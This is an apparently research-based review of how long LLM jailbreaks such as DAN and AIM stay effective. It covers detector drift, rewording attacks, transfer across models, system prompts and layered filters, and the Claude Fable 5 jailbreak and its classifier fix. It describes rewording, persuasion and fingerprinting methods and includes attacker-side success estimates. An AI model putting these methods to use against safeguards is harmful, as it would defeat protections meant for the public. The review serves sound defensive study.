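The June update made almost no difference, and the November update stopped most of the attacks at once. For a developer who always used the newest of these versions, a prompt that worked on 1 March would have kept working for about 250 days. The closeness to 240 is a coincidence. The estimate leaves out any filters that OpenAI changed on the ChatGPT website in between. A developer who stayed on the June version could have kept using the prompt for longer.

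The November version was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. When Shen and colleagues attached harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, to jailbreak prompts that had stopped working, the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves.

Less popular prompts did a little better. In a sample of 129 from the smaller groups, average success fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. OpenAI may not have come across those three, or the larger sample may have been more likely to include an exception.

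### The prompt and the technique

A jailbreak prompt is a particular text, and a technique is the idea behind it, such as asking the model to play a part. There are far fewer techniques than prompts. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 78 public prompts into ten patterns and found that 97% of the prompts involved some kind of pretending. Blocking one of these prompts does little to stop the others unless the model also learns to resist the pretence.

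Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts that the November version refused. When they changed about a tenth of the words in the most effective prompt, its success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original score. So the safeguard had blocked many prompts in their exact wording, but reworded versions could still work.

The best rewording method raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, slightly below the 41.6% for asking the question without a jailbreak prompt. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing on average by rewording a random old prompt, but would have gained a lot by starting with the best one.

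### A detector trained on last month's jailbreaks

Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so a company may also put a smaller detector in front of it and update the detector more often. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly such a detector goes out of date.

Piet and colleagues partly simulated a record of which jailbreaks people used each day, because the companies that have a real one can't share it for privacy reasons. They used data from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of this data from February to December 2023. For each day, the team drew ten prompts. Half the time they picked in proportion to a prompt's total votes, to imitate a novice who uses well-known prompts, and half the time in proportion to how fast its votes were rising, to imitate someone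 who follows the latest trends.

This gave 3,000 jailbreaks, each with a harmful request attached. The researchers added 900 more from Shen and colleagues' collection and elsewhere, after relabelling the collection by hand and discarding prompts that suited only one kind of request. They also added 19,650 ordinary requests from a public record of chatbot conversations.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At the later rate, an attacker with 20 new prompts would have a 68% chance of getting at least one past the detector, assuming the misses were independent. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) also found that detection can get worse on new prompts, and that how much worse depends on how those prompts work.

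Piet and colleagues then retrained their detector every week, using its own verdicts on that week's prompts as labels. Detection over the whole period rose from 95.8% to 99.7%, with the false alarm rate held at 0.1%. Using human labels for every prompt did no better.

This is surprising because a detector trained on its own labels can learn to accept the attacks it misses, as with intrusion detectors. Piet and colleagues think the retraining worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most of each week's new ones. It also needed enough human labels at the start. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly retraining made it slightly worse than no retraining (97.5% detection against 98.0%, at a 1% false-alarm rate).

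The simulation probably made the task easier too. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat used only 76 different texts, so a retrained detector had often processed the same text before with a different request. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get round it.

The retrained detector did badly on jailbreaks of a wholly new kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on two methods that search for the wording by computer, and it caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second system takes a suspicious prompt, swaps in other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 79% and 51% because it tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded, but it raised too many false alarms to be used on its own.

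Piet and colleagues tested a fixed detector against changing attacks, so the 5.5% measures how much an old detector misses. Measuring how long a jailbreak keeps working requires testing the same attack on newer models, which none of this work did.

### Old attacks on newer models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates for DAN and for AIM, another role-play prompt from 2023, on six models. The first figure in each cell is the success rate for a single try, and the second is the share of requests on which the prompt succeeded at least once in all the tries allowed:

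| Model | DAN | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 55.6% / 95% | 90.2% / 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3.2% / 8% | 1.4% / 5% |
| Llama 3 | 30.8% / 57% | 23.4% / 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% / 33% | 0.8% / 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

Both prompts almost never work on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose developers had seen them many times. They still work very well on Vicuna, a free model from March 2023. A copy of Vicuna downloaded then stays the same unless its owner installs an update. In the table, both prompts also worked far better on Llama 3 than on the older Llama 2, so newer models are not always safer.

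In a broader retest, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. It used 60 harmful questions and a small model trained to judge the answers. As expected, the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially when compared with older models in the same family.

Several of the methods adjust an attack's wording to suit a particular model. Where a method needed a model to work on, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o-mini and then reused the resulting texts, to save money and keep the comparison fair. For these methods, the decline is therefore mainly evidence that old texts become less effective. Running the same method afresh against the newest model might work considerably better.

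Huang and colleagues found, however, that small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave muddled answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the models' performance on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking effort. So even if fewer jailbreaks work on a more capable model, the ones that do are likely to produce better answers.

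### Success that depends on the judge

Huang and colleagues also found that some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported. Often the method had changed the request so much that the model willingly answered a different question, which earlier evaluations could count as a success. In those cases the attack had never worked as well as people thought, rather than becoming less effective over time.

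In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time under a common way of judging, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

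If a 2023 paper had used the first judge and a 2026 retest used the second, the attack would seem to have stopped working even on an unchanged model. So a drop in success rate between two model versions in one study, such as the one in Shen and colleagues' table, is much better evidence than a drop between two papers.

The number of tries can mislead in the other direction. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2. The stricter judge counted no successes with one try per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 tries each. A 0.7% chance of success per try would produce that result, and a retest with one try would nearly always find no success. Some of the successes may be errors by the judge, since it had 100 chances per request to make one.

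### The 0DIN catalogue

The most quoted recent retest comes from 0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks and catalogues them. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the catalogue's entries worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which 0DIN tested before Anthropic suspended access to it in June 2026.

Hall takes the counts as evidence that each release resists more of the old techniques than the last. That may well be true, but the counts can't establish how large the improvement is.

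He doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the success rate is unknown. The 130 successes on Opus 4.7 would be 87% of a catalogue with 150 entries, but 1% of one with 13,000. He also doesn't explain how 0DIN chose the entries, how many tries each one got, what counted as a success, or whether the catalogue was the same for all three tests.

The way the prompts were selected could by itself produce a decline. Hall describes the catalogue as everything that has ever worked, so each prompt in it defeated some earlier model. Such a collection will tend to do worse on any new model, even one that is no harder to jailbreak, because it doesn't yet include prompts that exploit the new model's particular weaknesses.

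The Fable 5 test also ended early. Hall calls 11 a minimum and expects the number to rise, but he doesn't say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried. If 0DIN had tried only an eighth of it, 11 successes would be about the same rate as on Opus 4.8. If 0DIN had tried all of it, the fall from 91 to 11 would be real for that set of jailbreaks, and the test would be missing the new attempts Hall expects from outside researchers.

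The post advertises a scanner that 0DIN sells for testing models against known jailbreaks, so the firm has a reason to stress that some old jailbreaks always get through. It has less reason to exaggerate the decline, which makes that claim somewhat more believable, but outsiders cannot check either claim without the catalogue.

### Old techniques on the models of 2026

To see whether techniques survive, researchers can apply them to new requests instead of reusing old texts. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, did this with nine published techniques and 100 harmful requests on three models that anyone can download. For each prompt they sampled up to 10,000 answers, and weighted them by how likely the model was to begin its answer that way. The result estimates the chance that an answer would be harmful:

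| Model | Average over the nine techniques | Best technique for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 47% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 | 23% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 8% | 44% |

The last column is closer than the averages to what an attacker would achieve, because he can try all nine techniques and needs only one to work. By that measure Gemma 4 is only a little better than Gemma 3, although the techniques' average success rate against it is half as high.

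With one simple rewording technique that other researchers had published by 2025, Gemma 4 gave harmful answers 58% of the time, compared with 4% for the plain requests. AIM, the role-play prompt from 2023, was also among the nine tested, but it wasn't in the top three on Gemma 4, so it succeeded at most 34% of the time, the rate for the third.

The Gemma 4 model was also more than twice as large as the Gemma 3 model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of age. Qwen 3.8 judged all the answers, including its own, so its low figures are less certain than the others.

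*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares kinds of attack on Anthropic's models and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges agree that the answer is harmful. Fixed rewritings, which disguise a request the same way every time, almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Persuasion and methods that adjust to the model's replies accounted for 94% of the successes on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. This fits the evidence from 2023 that developers can stop a fixed text more easily than an approach that attackers keep adapting.

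Persuasion, which needs no feedback from the model, had the most uneven record. It worked in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, but in 7.63% on Fable 5.1, a later update, so prompts that rarely worked on Fable 5 were still worth keeping. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 165 of them for a 50% chance of at least one success on Fable 5, and about nine on Fable 5.1.

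## One jailbreak across different models, instructions and filters

Retests of old prompts show whether a jailbreak still works as models change over the years. But an attacker may also face many different products at the same time. Each combines a model with the company's own instructions and often filters, and the attacker usually doesn't know which ones. Most published tests use a single model with no instructions or filters.

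### Twelve models trained on the same data

Companies build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, the company teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The computer shuffles the training data randomly in both stages, and pretraining also starts from random numbers. A setting called the seed determines the order of the data and the starting numbers.

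Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a model retrained on the same data would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They took three base models that an earlier project had pretrained on the same text with different seeds. They ran the same safety training on each base model four separate times, changing only the order of the examples. This produced twelve small models with a billion parameters each.

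The researchers tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections on every model. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. To account for this, the researchers collected 20 answers to each prompt from each model. A prompt's success rate on a model was the share of those answers that a classifier called WildGuard didn't label as refusals.

Only 151 of the prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model. Another 215 (6.7%) worked at most 10% of the time on every model. The remaining 88.6% worked better on some models than on others, or had a middling success rate on all of them. Averages alone would not have shown these differences, because the average success rate was between 46% and 51% on all twelve models.

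The 4.7% could be too low or too high. A prompt that truly works 90% of the time on each model has only a 68% chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 tries on one model, and less than a 1% chance of doing so on all twelve. The cutoff therefore excludes some prompts that work nearly everywhere. But WildGuard often mistook refusals for answers, which would raise the figure. Two of the researchers checked a sample from a larger set of models and agreed with only about 53% of the successes WildGuard had counted.

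### How often a jailbreak carries over

For the larger set, Chang and colleagues used 25 data recipes, each a different choice of source text and filtering. They pretrained three base models on each recipe and gave each one the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models. The carry-over rate is the share, among prompts that work at least nine times in ten on one model, that also work at least nine times in ten on a second.

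| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates | Carry-over rate | Strength of the top tenth of prompts on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

The correlations measure how closely the success rates of all the prompts agree between two models, corrected for the random error from sampling only 20 answers. For the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model, the last column compares the average success rate on the two models.

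Most of the drop in correlation comes from pretraining the model again, and changing the data as well adds little. Even repeating a pretraining run from the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic grow during training. A company that retrains its model from scratch therefore changes which jailbreaks work on it, even if it makes no deliberate changes.

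A prompt that doesn't carry over to another model may still work there some of the time. Between models that shared only their data, 0.21% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on one and at most one time in ten on the other. The published rates imply that about 22% of prompts were reliable on a typical model. So a prompt that was reliable on one model had only about a 0.5% chance of failing almost completely on the other, or about 0.9% if the data was different too.

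Most of the prompts that did not carry over must therefore have been somewhere in between. This matters little to an attacker who can retry, but much more to one whose account is suspended after the first failure.

Relying on whichever jailbreak did best in one test is also risky. The collection included 91 templates, which are reusable texts that can hold any harmful request. The best template on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs when the models came from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety training differed. Each template's score came from 5 to 24 prompts, so luck decided some of the close rankings. But the top tenth of prompts lost only about 7% of their strength as a group, so an attacker does better with several good jailbreaks than with only the top one.

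### When the safety training differs

All 150 models had the same safety training, unlike products from different companies. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public data of the same size. Two models built on the same base model but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.81 for models that came from different pretraining runs but had the same safety data.

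The experiment covered three base models from one recipe and only one alternative set of safety data, and the researchers didn't report a carry-over rate for it. Still, it suggests that 58.7% is too high an estimate for products from different companies. It also limits the paper's main claim, that the pretraining run matters far more than the pretraining data, to cases where the safety training stays the same.

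Success rates can also reveal which base model a product uses. With the same safety training, 50 random prompts identified the right pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. An attacker could in principle use this to choose which model to practise on. With different safety data, 50 prompts identified the right run only 14% of the time, and 1,000 prompts did so 87% of the time. At 20 answers per prompt, 1,000 prompts require 20,000 queries, nearly all of them harmful requests that a company could notice.

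The pattern was similar in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment with models the size of commercial ones, partly because each extra pretraining run is expensive.

### The same model with different instructions

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The prompt might tell the model to act as a travel agent or keep a friendly tone. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such ordinary instructions change how well a jailbreak works.

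The researchers tested three published attack methods on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. For each harmful request, they built a jailbreak against the model in its default state. They then sent the same text to the model under five other system prompts, each giving it one of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. None of these prompts mentioned safety, and without a jailbreak the models never complied with the harmful requests in any state.

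One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% of the time when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% by default to 2% under one of the personalities. The models ran without random sampling, so random variation in the answers can't explain these changes.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was in the default state. This would happen in about 17 or 18 combinations if all six states were equally likely to be the most vulnerable, so the default state isn't especially vulnerable, even though the attacks were built against it. The size of the changes is better evidence than this count that instructions matter.

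It doesn't seem possible to pick a safe personality. The conscientious prompt that raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points raised another's by 4 points and left the third's unchanged. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind users share. A jailbreak that succeeded 14% of the time by default succeeded between 4% and 64% of the time under these roles.

Newer models may be less sensitive to their system prompts. But every company writes its own system prompt and most keep it private, so an outsider who tests a jailbreak on the same model with a different one could get a very misleading result.

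### Why jailbreaks transfer at all

Despite this variation, models trained on different data still had a correlation of 0.779, partly because some templates work well on all models and some requests are easy to get answered on all of them. Chang and colleagues measured this on 1,212 prompts that combined the 91 templates with 300 requests. On these prompts, the correlation between models trained on different data fell from 0.74 to 0.37 when they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request.

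A likely explanation for the rest of the agreement is that models trained on similar text represent requests in similar ways, so text that hides the harm from one model also hides it from others. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction inside the model, meaning a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model refuses. Park and colleagues report that a model's position along such a direction strongly predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed, and that this position varies with the system prompt.

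Chang and colleagues tested the idea by editing a model while it ran. For each prompt, they set the strength of its refusal signal to match that in a model from another pretraining run. Jailbreak success then correlated much more strongly between the two models. This correlation is higher for two models built on the same base than for two from separate runs, and the edit closed about 49% of that gap. When the researchers applied the values to the wrong prompts, the correlation fell below its level before the edit.

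A single number per prompt therefore accounted for roughly half of the difference between these runs. This is good evidence that separately trained models refuse through a similar mechanism, and a jailbreak that weakens it in one model could well weaken it in another. But the edit was tested only on small models that shared one data recipe and the same safety training.

### Filters around the model

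A company can also add filters that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested jailbreaks against the model and filters together and found that nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. They suggest that earlier studies, which tested only the model, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

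That is probably right, but a jailbreak that some filter can detect may still get past the filter that a particular product uses. Suppose that five filters each catch half of all jailbreaks, independently. Together they catch 97%, but a product that uses only one of them misses half. A company could run all five, but each one also blocks some ordinary requests, and Xin and colleagues say that filters still need a better balance between missing jailbreaks and blocking ordinary requests.

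The gain from running several filters also depends on whether they miss the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for this. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the jailbreaks, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, which is 0 if they fail independently and higher if they tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose each filter misses 20 jailbreaks out of 100. If ρ is 0, both miss 4. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 12, and if ρ is 1, both miss the same 20 and the second filter adds nothing.

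### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an easily jailbroken model. One was a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. The others included a filter for unlikely-looking text, two detectors that monitor Vicuna's internal activity, and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

When the researchers ran all seven filters on the same 800 jailbreak prompts, two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. The researchers had set most of the filters to block just 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting several blocked few or none of the jailbreak prompts. A high correlation can therefore mean that the filters are too lenient rather than that they work in the same way.

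The researchers also attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests got through. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The results show no sign that any particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness beyond this, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects.

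In the final test, all seven safeguards together let through 2% of the attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57%. The best of those six let through 65% on its own, and the separate tests had predicted that the six combined would let through 47%.

The researchers conclude that separate tests make a combination look stronger than it is. But part of the gap may come from chance variation between attack runs. Two runs against the bare model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but by the formula above, both would succeed on only 67%. Counting only the requests that got through in every separate test would therefore suggest an improvement even if the safeguards did nothing.

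Running all seven safeguards also caused many false alarms. The bare model failed to answer 8% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The figure rose to 26% with the guard model and 83% with all seven safeguards. Hardly any company would accept that for a one-percentage-point improvement over the guard model, so real products are likely to use fewer or more lenient filters.

### Attacks that take the filters into account

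Alotaibi and Ahmed compared plain requests, requests with one fixed string of text added to the end, and a computer search that built a separate prompt of ordinary sentences for each request. The search could take each safeguard into account. These are the shares of attempts that produced a harmful answer:

| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed string | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% |
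| Filter for unlikely text | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Vote over scrambled copies of the prompt | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The filter for unlikely text stopped every attack that used the fixed string but almost none of the attacks built by the search. A company that tested the filter only against the fixed string would have thought it stopped every attack.

Tailoring prompts to a specific safeguard helped very little, though. Excluding the guard model, the search's prompts beat the safeguards they were built against 71.7% of the time and ones they weren't built against 69.5%. Most of the search's advantage over the fixed string seems to have come from using natural sentences and fitting the prompt to each request.

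This comparison is weak evidence about stronger filters, because several of the safeguards blocked so little that prompts had nothing to adapt to. Only the guard model was strong. Prompts built against it got past it 3 times in 100 and other prompts about once in 100, which is too few to measure the benefit of tuning. The guard model's success rate also depended a lot on the kind of attack. A different attack, in which another language model kept rewriting the prompt, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

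### From one bare model to an unknown product

Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that works at least nine times in ten on a bare model he can test, and he wants to know how many of 100 products it will work on equally reliably. The products' models have similar safety training, but he can't learn from his test how many of the products have filters. At the carry-over rate for models with different data, he should expect about 59 if none has a filter, about 30 if half have a guard model that lets 3% of jailbreaks through, and about two if they all have one.

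These numbers don't account for the system prompts, which could raise or lower the success rates. They also mean that a jailbreak that fails on the bare model may still be dangerous elsewhere. Anyone who tested only the default state of Llama-2-7B, where the attack succeeded 2% of the time, would have thought it useless.

Testing a jailbreak on one bare model is more informative about products with the same base model and safety training than about other products, because jailbreak success rates on such models were almost identical. For other products, it would be better to test several separately pretrained models, under a few ordinary system prompts and behind at least one strong filter. Testing more copies of the same base model adds little, as with the five versions of YOLO.

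An attacker who is uncertain about the model can also compensate by trying several different jailbreaks, though a guard model that detects the harmful request itself could stop them all.

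## Claude Fable 5: from a reported jailbreak to its repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and protects it largely with filters that detect harmful requests. Within three days of the release, a reported jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic shut it down worldwide. Anthropic later restored the model with a new filter. The case gives dates for both the discovery of a jailbreak and its repair, although most of the details come from Anthropic.

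### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products built on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

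| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

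Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said it had received only verbal evidence. It complied with the directive, but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

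The main cause of the order was probably a report by researchers at Amazon, although some accounts blame a different jailbreak that had gone viral online. On 12 June Anthropic said it had reviewed the report that it believed was behind the order, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names Amazon as the source. The letter gave no details, so this is Anthropic's account of the government's reasons. But the company spent two weeks going through the Amazon report with the government, and the controls ended once it had a fix for the technique in that report, which supports its account.

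### What the Amazon researchers found

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's first statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It didn't mention the exploit code, which was reported in the post of 30 June.

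Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including the small and much cheaper Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

The comparison with other models is the strongest part of this argument. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, an attacker gains very little by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get it. The word "routine" is harder to accept. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and it includes developing exploits. So the jailbreak seems to have produced one thing the filters were meant to prevent, even if that example was easy to get elsewhere.

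The demonstration also can't show whether the same request would have made Fable 5 reveal vulnerabilities that only it could find. A researcher who tests a jailbreak on easy vulnerabilities will get results that weaker models can match. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but it doesn't describe a test on harder targets.

### How long the technique worked

The public could use the technique for about three days, from the launch until the shutdown. The new classifier kept it from working again when the model returned. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running while it worked on the fix, the technique might have lasted up to 18 days longer.

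The repair took at most eighteen days, counting from the government's order to the announcement of the new classifier. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready. The company could have finished it within a week and spent the rest of the time on testing and negotiation.

The starting date is also uncertain. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June. If Anthropic heard about the technique on launch day, the repair took up to 21 days.

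The Cylance bypass kept working on the home edition for weeks after the vendor had fixed its own servers. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, use the model over the internet and can't keep an old copy, so a new classifier can protect all of them at about the same time.

### The new classifier

Anthropic fixed the problem by training an improved safety classifier, and it reports no change to the underlying model. Changing only the classifier avoids slow retraining of the model and the risk of making it worse at other tasks.

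Anthropic has published research on how it builds such filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers write a set of rules, the constitution, describing what the model may and may not help with. A language model then uses these rules to generate many example conversations, and the researchers train the classifier on them. To cover a new kind of misuse, they can change the rules and generate more examples.

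*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a newer version with two stages. The first check runs on every conversation, using the model's own internal activity, and takes little compute. It passes anything suspicious to a second check, which takes more compute and reads the request and the answer together. This helps with jailbreaks that have the model answer in code words, because such answers look harmless without the request. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, the testers found no universal jailbreak, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says that Anthropic's current system, introduced earlier in 2026, catches bad prompts more reliably than the previous one and costs far less to run.

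Fable 5's filters are much stricter than the 0.05% suggests. Anthropic deliberately made them block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. In an invented example, a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests become truly harmful at 80. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, a trick that lowers the score by 15 points will get a request that scores 70 through, but not one that scores 80 or more. An attacker needs a trick that lowers the score by at least 20 points to get anything harmful. However, the margin also prevents ordinary users from getting answers to requests that score between 60 and 80.

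Users immediately noticed the filters catching harmless requests. Understanding AI reports that the day after Fable 5's release, the filters sent the question "What is protein?" to the older model. Anthropic seems to have fixed that example within a day or so. But the classifier it added for the Amazon technique flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. According to The Decoder, users had already found the first version too restrictive.

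### The technique and its variants

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If 1% of attempts got past the classifier, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need 69 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Nearly all of those attempts would trigger the classifier, which could draw attention to the account.

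The company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them, so readers can infer little from the figure about what happens when someone rewords the technique or pursues the same goal another way. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, rewording was enough to make the best public jailbreak work again, and the new classifier could have the same weakness.

This classifier probably covers many rewordings of the reported prompts. Anthropic says that it targets the behaviour in the report, which suggests that it detects attempts to find vulnerabilities rather than a particular wording. The extra false alarms fit this explanation. Programmers often make very similar requests to read code and fix its flaws, but a filter that recognized only the researchers' exact prompts would rarely block them. The classifier may be much less effective against an attacker who disguises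 the task as something other than code repair.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about the system in general, but the assessment includes the version that the Amazon researchers had bypassed, so it doesn't measure how much the repair helped.

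### An independent test in July

Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safety of AI models, published a comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software to recombine them. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks.

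They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, and estimated how much an attacker with their software would have to spend to find one:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, over $14,000 |
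| Claude Fable 5 | none found, over $14,000 |

This is good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak with publicly known methods than some of its competitors, but it isn't a retest of the Amazon technique. A jailbreak that only gets the model to find vulnerabilities in code would fail on most other harmful requests, so it wouldn't count as universal even if it worked every time.

The $14,000 is also a lower limit for an attacker who puts in little effort of their own. FAR.AI found that for some models, expert attackers could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A different method can still break a model that passes this test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Their article came out five days after the leaderboard, and Gleave runs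 FAR.AI.

The results also apply only to Fable 5 as it was in July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. That version was more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5 in the red-team study of Anthropic's models. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the Amazon technique or its variants on either version since the repair.

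### Narrow, expensive and quickly noticed

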